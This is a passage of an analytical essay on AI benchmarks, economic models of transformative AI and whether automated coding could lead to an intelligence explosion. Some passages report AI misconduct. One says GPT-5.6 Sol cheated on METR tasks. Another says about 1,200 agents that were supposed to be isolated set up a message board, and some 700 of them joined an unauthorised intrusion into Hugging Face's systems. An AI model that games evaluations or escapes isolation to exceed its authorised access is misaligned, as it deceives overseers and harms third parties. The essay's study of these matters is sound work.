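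GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers more ordinary office work. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by an experienced professional, without knowing which is which. The model succeeds if they rate its version at least as good. A success shows that one piece of work was good, but not that the next would be or that the model could have worked out which document the client needed. Scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Verify by Doing*, for example, used only the 133 of the 220 public tasks that its tools could handle, and graded them with marking schemes.

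METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance at tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

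In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An employer would presumably use the 11-hour figure, since faking a result doesn't complete the work.

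The longer figures would be doubtful even without the cheating. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 31 take people eight hours or longer (METR 2026), and only five take 16 hours or longer. A horizon of 71 hours is therefore mostly a guess about tasks that aren't in the suite. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR adds that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

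A 50% chance of success is also far below what most jobs require. If a model fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, its chance of success is 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the horizon. For a horizon of 11.3 hours, success reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The assumption is crude, because some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length, but it explains how a model can sometimes finish a day's work and still need supervision on a one-hour task.

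All these tests together cover a small part of what people do for a living. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 public benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered with 18,797 tasks in American jobs and found that they cover 924, or about 5%. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. The results so far support him, since Epoch AI handed over only one step of one task to AI. But the gains on AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index within a year suggest that change could still be fast.

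### Learning on the job

None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether a model improves with experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this was the main thing keeping language models from replacing workers. His argument has four steps:

1. Employees become valuable mostly by building up context, examining their mistakes and improving with practice.
2. A language model's weights stay the same while it works, so it doesn't improve in this way.
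3. Written instructions can't replace practice.
4. So a model remains roughly as useful as a clever person on the first day, however clever it is.

Patel defended the third step with an analogy in which a saxophone teacher lets a student try once, sends her away when she makes a mistake, and writes notes for the next student. However good the notes become, no student who reads them will play well at the first attempt.

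One reply is that notes work better for a model than for a saxophonist, because much office knowledge consists of facts and rules. A note that one supplier always forgets the order number is nearly as useful as having learned it from experience. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that preserve details the tool's summaries of long sessions could lose, such as why an earlier fix failed.

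A second substitute is to give the model the whole record to read. On OpenAI's test of finding one of several similar items in a very long text, Astra scored 96.3% at lengths between about half a million and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, or what an employee hears and reads in 25 days at 30,000 words a day. So Astra can fairly reliably look things up in about a month of experience, which is much shorter than a career.

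Looking something up is also different from having learned from it. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it still produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while one of the organisation's designers made a clean and simple one. The model had the examples in its context, but it didn't extract from them whatever the designer had absorbed from years of making charts. This is only one chart, but it is the kind of failure that Patel's third step predicts.

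Games provide some evidence on both sides. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%. Those players have had years of practice, which suggests that experience matters a great deal and that Astra's general ability doesn't make up for the lack of it. But Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, which is easier than the original's hardest setting. The sequel came out this year, and Astra knows much less about it. A model can evidently play a fairly new game well without the practice a person would need.

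Retraining is the most direct answer to the second step. A developer could collect records of a model's work, mark what went well and update the weights every few weeks. This could even work better than human learning, since one update would pass on the lessons of thousands of workplaces to every copy. Retraining is hardest for knowledge specific to one firm, which is where Patel's argument is strongest. The firm may not want to share its records, and reinforcement learning works poorly with a few hundred examples that lack clear scores. Careless training can also damage other skills, as it did when Huan and colleagues taught a model mathematics by imitation.

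Patel's argument holds much better for some jobs than for others. Firms pay temporary staff and outside consultants who arrive knowing nothing about the business, and a model that was brilliant on its first day but never improved could do much of their work. It would make a poor head of accounts, because that job depends on knowing the firm's history, such as why the figures looked strange three years ago.

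### Whether uneven abilities rule out generality

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that people's abilities are uneven too, but in a different pattern from models'. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions. People did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The models' figures come from the smaller final set of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty, an error critics would call a hallucination if a model made it.

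A person judged on the subjects models do best would look just as uneven as the models do, so it would be inconsistent to call people general but deny that a model is, merely because it has gaps. Definitions that require competence at most tasks allow for such gaps. Only definitions that allow no failures, such as Legg's, would disqualify a model for a single weakness.

The gaps in models' abilities matter more for employment, because employers have designed jobs around abilities that nearly every applicant has. A model with a different mix of abilities, but as broad a range as a person's, would fail at more jobs than the person would, partly because of how those jobs were designed. In an economy designed around language models, a job could require reading half a million words in a morning, which human applicants would struggle to do.

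The complaint on Daily Nous that models' errors are hard to predict also has some support. In Kelly and colleagues' final set, models did no better on questions that all four people had answered correctly (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%). Mollick thinks the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. But Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors. In about a quarter of the question groups, it couldn't answer all four versions of an easy question consistently.

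A jagged profile is compatible with general intelligence on most definitions, but it is still a good reason not to give a model somebody's whole job. A firm can instead give the model the steps it does reliably and leave the others to people, as Epoch AI has begun to do with its charts.

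## Whether an uneven AI can transform an economy

If every firm gave language models the steps they do reliably and left the rest to people, the economy might gain a little or a great deal. Several economic models describe what determines the size of the gain, and most have no term for general intelligence. The gain depends far more on the work that people still have to do.

### What counts as transformative

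*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is widely used, and the paper adds three more concrete ways to qualify. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a transition. It could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly. Only the test based on jobs and wages requires ability across the whole economy, and Karnofsky says AI could be transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have".

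*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) uses a single threshold, which is replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. It also counts narrow systems, so a large collection of specialised tools could qualify even if none of them had broad abilities.

Economists have an older term, general-purpose technology, for a technology that starts with a lot of room for improvement and eventually has many uses and many benefits for other industries. Steam power, electricity and the computer are standard examples. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term to distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that even a determined group with ample resources could not undo it.

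| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The long-run trend in human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

On this scale, electricity falls one level short of what Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and this gap may be part of the reason. Someone who says AI will be "transformative, like electricity" is making a much smaller claim than Karnofsky's.

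The example of electricity also helps distinguish two meanings of "general" that people tend to confuse when they argue about language models. An electric motor only turns a shaft, but it became a general-purpose technology because thousands of different jobs need a turning shaft, and people supplied all the intelligence. A language model could also be a general-purpose technology, even if it failed every definition of general intelligence, because thousands of jobs need text or software.

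Steam is a complicated precedent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians disagree about how much steam engines alone contributed to the industrial revolution, and that no single technology has clearly caused a change on that scale. Steam developed alongside coal mining, factories and, later, railways. If language models follow the same pattern, they would need other inventions to transform the economy, and some of those might have to supply the abilities that models lack.

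### The gain from automating part of the work

The simplest estimate multiplies the share of an economy's costs that a model can reduce by the size of the reduction. Suppose a model can help with tasks that make up 5% of costs, and makes them 30% cheaper. Total costs fall by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, so the same people and machines can produce about 1.5% more. Even if the model did those tasks for free, the saving could not exceed 5%. The gain comes only once, and spread over ten years it adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth.

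Most disputes about this kind of estimate are about the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites two estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth over a decade, one below 0.1 percentage points and the other 0.7. Economists reached the higher figure after questioning the empirical choices behind the lower one.

The calculation leaves out new uses. If software becomes 30% cheaper, firms will commission programs that weren't worth buying before. These add little when the price change is modest, because they were worth less than the old price. If the price falls a thousandfold, they could matter a great deal. Computing is the obvious test, and it did not speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desk today holds roughly 100 million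 times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive". American growth stayed at around 2% a year.

### Weak links

Jones argues that tasks in an economy are mostly complements, so more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. A building firm with unlimited architectural drawings and one bricklayer still builds slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, or "weak link", even if every other task is infinitely abundant.

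The idea suggests that models that excel at code might add little to the economy through software alone. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, an infinite amount of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy.

That figure depends on how strongly tasks complement one another and on what happens to the people who used to write the software. Suppose the tasks combine through a harmonic mean, a moderately strong form of complementarity, and a free and unlimited AI takes over a share s of costs. If everyone else carries on as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If the displaced workers and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, and are as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place, the factor is 1/(1 − s)².

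| Share of costs the AI takes over | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

So a model that was perfect only at software would have a small economic effect, while one that was perfect at half the economy's work would at least double output. In every row, the AI has unlimited skill at the tasks it can do, and only the share of work it covers changes. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report a similar result for research and development by the economist Ben Jones, who found that covering many tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few.

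In the United States since 1950, most of the benefit from better machines seems to have come from using them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that over this period, machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their historical rate. The exact figure deserves some caution because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and the summary of their talk in February put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. They also warn in the paper that their numbers may change.

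When Jones and Tonetti run the model forwards, growth speeds up very slowly if AI continues the historical pattern, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to this idea, and quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's results in which an explosion in growth might be detectable some time after 2100. The date isn't a reliable forecast, since it can move by decades depending on the assumptions, but in both versions growth accelerates slowly at first.

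A stricter form of the argument takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It assumes that the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others. If a product needs ten steps, each done at 90% of perfect quality, it is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its potential value. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, that rises to 90%. Perfecting the remaining human step would then add 10 percentage points of value, compared with about 4 before automation. An employer would therefore pay considerably more for someone who is very good at that step, even though such weak links slow growth.

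Weak links can also make an uneven AI dangerous, because narrow ability may be enough to damage an economy even if it does little to grow the whole of it. Jones observes that breaking one link can do great damage, so a model that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it failed at office work.

### Work that growth needs

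An economy could presumably keep growing with a fixed number of string quartets, so weak-link models can't be quite right to treat every task as essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) therefore divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, logistics, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without limiting growth. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and possibly academic economics.

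Which abilities an AI lacks therefore matters, as well as how many. Output might still grow without limit if AI could never run a hotel, but not if it could do everything except deliver goods. Literature, design and customer support are all on the supplementary list, which weakens the case that a model good mainly at drafting and ideas could transform an economy. Software is on neither list, but energy, logistics and science all use a great deal of it. Restrepo calls his examples illustrative and expects the boundary between the lists to depend on what people come to want.

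He then asks what would happen if AI could do all work. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn a finite amount of computing power into any kind of useful work. That amount may be so large that AGI could exist for years without anyone using it for most jobs. As computing power grows, however, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. From then on, people and computers add to each other's output instead of multiplying it, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

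Suppose replacing the entire human workforce would take 10 units of computing power. If the economy has 90 units, people account for at most 10% of the combined total and so earn at most 10% of income. With 990 units, the limit is 1%, and the owners of computers receive nearly all the growth. A person's wage needn't have fallen, because it settles at or below the cost of the computing that would replace them, and that cost is the same in both cases.

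Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Any representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much to keep them from leaving. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy whose price the AI economy has bid up. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of these resources, which is more convincing for energy than for land.

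The path to that point could be smooth or rough. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the tasks that need least of it first, and wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful and the missing ingredient is a method, firms automate a task as soon as a model can do it. Workers whose last remaining task goes this way lose their wage premium overnight. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

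### An economy of coders and writers

Shane Legg returned to these questions in October 2026 with two economists, Alex Imas and Andrew Koh. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, keep the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals from Legg's 2007 paper with Hutter, but apply it to firms, because firms are what compete in a market. Their example economy has fourteen people and two skills:

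| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing skills, 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing). A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and it explains how a group of people can beat an AI that is more competent than any one of them.

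Under the formula, improving only the stronger ability adds little to competence. If an agent's coding rises from 9 to 100 while its writing stays at 1, its competence rises only from 1.8 to 1.98, and further coding gains cannot raise it above 2. Raising its writing from 1 to 2 while coding stayed at 9 would have increased its competence to 3.3.

But a firm can hire people to do the writing. Suppose it combines three human writers with one AI agent that has a skill of 100 in coding and 1 in writing. Average coding is 25.75 and average writing is 7, which gives a competence of about 11, more than double the best human team's. By itself, the AI is barely better than a lone human coder. The firm's competence still can't exceed 18, however well the AI codes, because the writers' skill is only 9. The six human coders are worse off, since the firm now needs writers and has a better coder than any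 of them. This example is probably the best short answer to sceptics who think an uneven tool can't matter much, because it shows that the tool's effect depends on whether other workers can cover its weaknesses.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Extra workers let a firm divide its work more finely and build on one another's output, but they also bring meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. In the example, output per worker is highest when a firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c is their average coordination. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because each added worker makes the others more productive. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

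The human coordinators illustrate how tests of individuals can mislead. A coordinator has the lowest competence in the economy, so a benchmark that tested each worker separately would rank her last. She would earn 0.70 working alone, but she earns 2.41 in a team of seven because she makes the other six more productive.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add an AI that firms can copy as often as they like for 1 unit per copy. People who don't work in these firms get 0.25 elsewhere. The firms sell to two markets, a large one that absorbs almost any quantity and a small niche one. The four cases differ in how good the AI is at the two tasks and at coordination.

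| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

*Minimal AGI* matches the average person working alone. Nobody loses a job, but coders and writers earn 30% less, because cheap copies increase supply and lower the price of what everyone makes. Matching the average person is a much easier standard than the one Legg described in 2025, under which failing a single ordinary task disqualifies a system. An AI with a human coder's uneven skills of 9 and 1 would meet the easier standard's competence requirement, since 1.8 is above the human average of 1.69. Legg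 has now used the same term for both standards, though the sceptic's language model could meet only one of them.

*Supercompetent* AI codes and writes better than any human but coordinates no better than the average person. AI firms still work best with about seven members. Coordinators now earn more than coders and writers because each coordinator can improve the output of very productive machines.

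*Supercooperative* AI is only average at coding and writing, but its coordination is above 1. A single giant AI firm takes over the large market, and some human coordinators lose their jobs. This case is the most surprising because the economy changes drastically even though the AI is far worse at coding than a human coder.

*Superintelligence* is better than everyone at everything and produces one giant firm. All the coders and writers still have jobs in the niche market, at a wage barely above what they could earn elsewhere. Imas and colleagues describe only an AI near the threshold of superintelligence, and they don't claim that these jobs would survive further progress.

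The wage figures look worse than they are because they are measured in units of what a copy of the AI costs, and the price of the firms' products falls too. In every row of the table, a coder's wage buys about 14 units of output at the price in the niche market, or in the large market where there is no AI. Coders lose little if they spend their wages mostly on things AI helps make, but nearly everything if they spend them mostly on rent. The example has no housing market, so it doesn't show which case applies.

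When people and AI work in the same firm, employment falls gradually because the firm replaces people a few at a time as the AI's skills improve. When they work in separate firms, employment can fall all at once because the human firms survive until the AI firms become cheaper. In one version of the model, where people can earn 1 elsewhere and the AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs when the AI's coordination passes about 0.85. The paper infers that a change too small for any benchmark to detect could reorganise an economy close to such a threshold. That is possible, but the drop is so sudden partly because all twelve people are equally productive and could earn the same elsewhere. Real workers differ, so real firms would probably fail one after another.

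Good coordination can also keep people employed even when AI is better at every task. In another of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at each of 100 tasks, and people's coordination is 0.95. Given the paper's other numbers, people keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.88.

Imas uses this model to explain why rapid progress in AI has so far changed the economy so little. In his view, benchmarks test a single agent, which is "the wrong economic object". He thinks the more important changes may come from coordination, which most benchmarks don't track. He also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

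Much of the evidence in the paper suggests that present AI systems coordinate poorly. In one set of tests, teams of agents failed 41 to 87% of their tasks. Another estimate implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60%, although that ignores the value of finishing sooner. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Imas and colleagues also present an incident during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 as a breakdown of coordination. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board, and some 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the company Hugging Face. This was certainly a breakdown of control, but a joint operation by 700 agents is also evidence that models can coordinate on a scale few human teams manage.

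Nobody has measured people's coordination on this paper's scale, and the numbers in its examples were invented to illustrate the mechanisms and are explicitly not forecasts. The paper makes a good case that testers should measure how much a team of agents gains from each additional member, but it can't show how close current models are to 1.

### Full AGI and slow adoption

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, thinks economists who predict modest growth haven't taken the idea of AGI seriously. He defines AGI very strictly, as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. With that definition, he needs only a standard textbook model to make his argument.

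1. Treat each AGI as an additional worker. Start with 100 million of them, all in the United States, and let the number double every year.
2. The effective workforce soon roughly doubles every year too.
3. In the textbook model, labour earns two thirds of income, so doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3). That is growth of 59% a year. (Cunningham's draft says one third, which understates his own formula.)
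4. The extra output pays for more machines and buildings, so capital grows as well, and soon output roughly doubles every year.
5. Eventually land, energy or minerals run short.

The starting number is roughly how many advanced AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, counted as equivalents of one Nvidia model, so he assumes that one such chip can do one person's work. That could easily be wrong. But if it took a hundred chips, annual doubling would make up the difference in less than seven years, so the assumption affects the date much more than the conclusion.

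Cunningham answers the weak-link argument by saying that an AI which leaves a bottleneck for people to deal with is not yet AGI. He says that Joshua Gans's 2026 paper on O-rings and Jones and Tonetti's paper predict modest growth because they assume AGI is decades away. He is largely right about Jones and Tonetti, at least. Their model produces infinite incomes once the last weak links are gone, so they agree with Cunningham about what full AGI would do and disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive. Restrepo's view is also closer to Cunningham's than it sounds. Restrepo says that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, but in his model without automated science, output grows as fast as computing power does, so if computing power doubled every year, the economy would eventually double every year too.

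The best-known case for slower change comes from Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal technology". Narayanan says they expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, so their normal technology is transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition. They use "normal" to describe how AI spreads, not to suggest that it is mundane, as many people assume. Someone makes an invention, others turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work.

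Electricity shows why adoption can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. A law firm that uses a model to draft the same documents for the same approval process may resemble a factory that replaced only its central engine. Narayanan also thinks the pace is partly a choice. He wants researchers to set clear boundaries on which work they hand over to AI, and he warns of a political backlash if they don't.

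Cunningham thinks slow adoption would make little difference. If actual output closes only 3.4% of the gap to potential output each year, half of any fixed gap remains after twenty years. But if potential output doubles annually, the same rate of adoption raises actual output by about 3% in the first year, 10% in the second and 55% in the fifth, when it reaches nearly three times its starting level. Growth speeds up because the gap widens each year, so closing 3.4% of it adds more output.

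The weak assumption is that adoption always covers the same fraction of the gap. In the fifth year of this calculation alone, firms would have to put into use new capacity equal to the entire original economy. If retraining, construction and regulation limited output growth to 5% a year, the economy would be at most 28% larger after five years, whatever AI could do in principle. Economists can't use history to decide which assumption is better, because no earlier technology doubled an economy's potential every year.

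Whether an uneven AI can transform an economy probably depends on how uneven it is. AGI in Cunningham's sense could do the work of adoption itself, including redesigning the factory, retraining the staff, drafting the permit applications and building the new plant. Most of the usual causes of delay would then be tasks it could perform, though people could still refuse to let it. A model that is excellent at code and poor at judgement can't do most of that work, so adoption has to wait for people who can. Narayanan's argument is therefore strong for AI like today's and much weaker for AI that can do everything, while Cunningham's has little bearing on today's models.

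Much of this dispute is about what terms mean. Economists who call the effects of AI "modest" are usually describing a system with gaps in its abilities, while Cunningham is describing one without gaps. Narayanan accepts both "normal" and "transformative" as descriptions of AI, although the words sound like opposites. Stating the definitions would remove these disagreements without changing anyone's mind about the facts.

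Economists don't know what share of costs a given model can take over, how easily people can cover for its weaknesses, or whether firms will adopt it faster when the possible gains are larger. Researchers can investigate these questions about firms and tasks without deciding whether a language model is intelligent.

Narayanan expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

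## Whether automated coding could lead to general AI

AI that improves itself need not start out general. A model that is excellent at code and mediocre at everything else might still speed up AI research, and that research might then produce a system with the abilities the first model lacked. The argument runs:

1. AI research is mostly software work.
2. Language models can do that work.
3. More research effort produces faster progress in AI.
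4. That progress carries over to abilities other than software.
5. So models that are good at code could lead to general AI, even if they never become general themselves.

Sceptics can't dismiss this by calling language models coding tools, because the argument starts from the skill they already grant.

People often call the process recursive self-improvement. Two METR researchers point out that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth ever faster, or for AI that improves itself without people (METR, 2026). In the loosest sense, it is already happening. The most important possibility here is an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. That definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter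 and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research before most other work, because the research is done on computers, has many clear measures of success and is familiar to AI companies. But AI research also involves choosing questions and interpreting odd results, and it requires a large number of chips.

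### When progress speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Whether there would be depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software efficiency. It doubles when a model with the same abilities needs half as much computing power.
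- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research effort, or the effective number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

While people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all the research, doubling efficiency (A) would let a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which would double E as well. The growth rate of A would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

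| r | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The top row uses the average of estimates for three areas of AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). The 4.5 months is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The same formula gives infinite efficiency two months later, so it can describe only the start of an explosion. Physical limits on computing must eventually push r below 1.

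The evidence that r is above 1 is weak. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also rely on a crude measure of research effort, the number of people publishing papers in an area. We can't tell from these data which row of the table we would be in.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers at the start, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They estimate that the company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a day's worth of research. The 20 million figure assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would give it all the chips that now serve customers.

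### Running short of experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so fixed computing power can stop an explosion that would otherwise have happened. Suppose that effort is the square root of the product of researchers and experiments, and that r is 1.4 when both double together. Doubling only the researchers raises effort by half a doubling, which yields 0.7 doublings of efficiency, and progress fades as in the bottom row of the table. If effort is instead the harmonic mean of the two, and they start equal, even an infinite number of researchers can't more than double effort.

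The published estimates of r count only researchers, so we shouldn't simply halve them. But they come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and more chips may have made possible some of the gains attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates too high for a period when computing power is fixed.

Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, which might remove the problem. It wouldn't if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as capable as the newest ones, because the experiments would then grow as fast as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both assumptions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers could largely make up for a lack of computing power unless experiments must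 keep up with the largest models. Each assumption has some support. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale and fairly small ones at small scale.

AI progress so far has come from both better software and more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, but estimates of the rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so it is unclear whether software or chips have contributed more.

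Searching for better algorithms takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for improvements more than it would slow their use.

Computing power can also grow. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and companies can buy more of them with revenue from coding tools. So a model that is good only at code contributes to later models through both the research it does and the revenue it brings in. The revenue has a much slower effect because data centres take years to build.

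Some delays do not depend on the number of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and if every generation of models needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the researchers were. Developers can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Progress could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. If two stages of training each account for half the cost and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding.

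### How much models speed up research now

AI companies already delegate a great deal of their work to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. They also cite its figures that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used a fairly vague prompt to have GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna.

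Writing more code does not necessarily produce more research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and models may well write longer code than people do.

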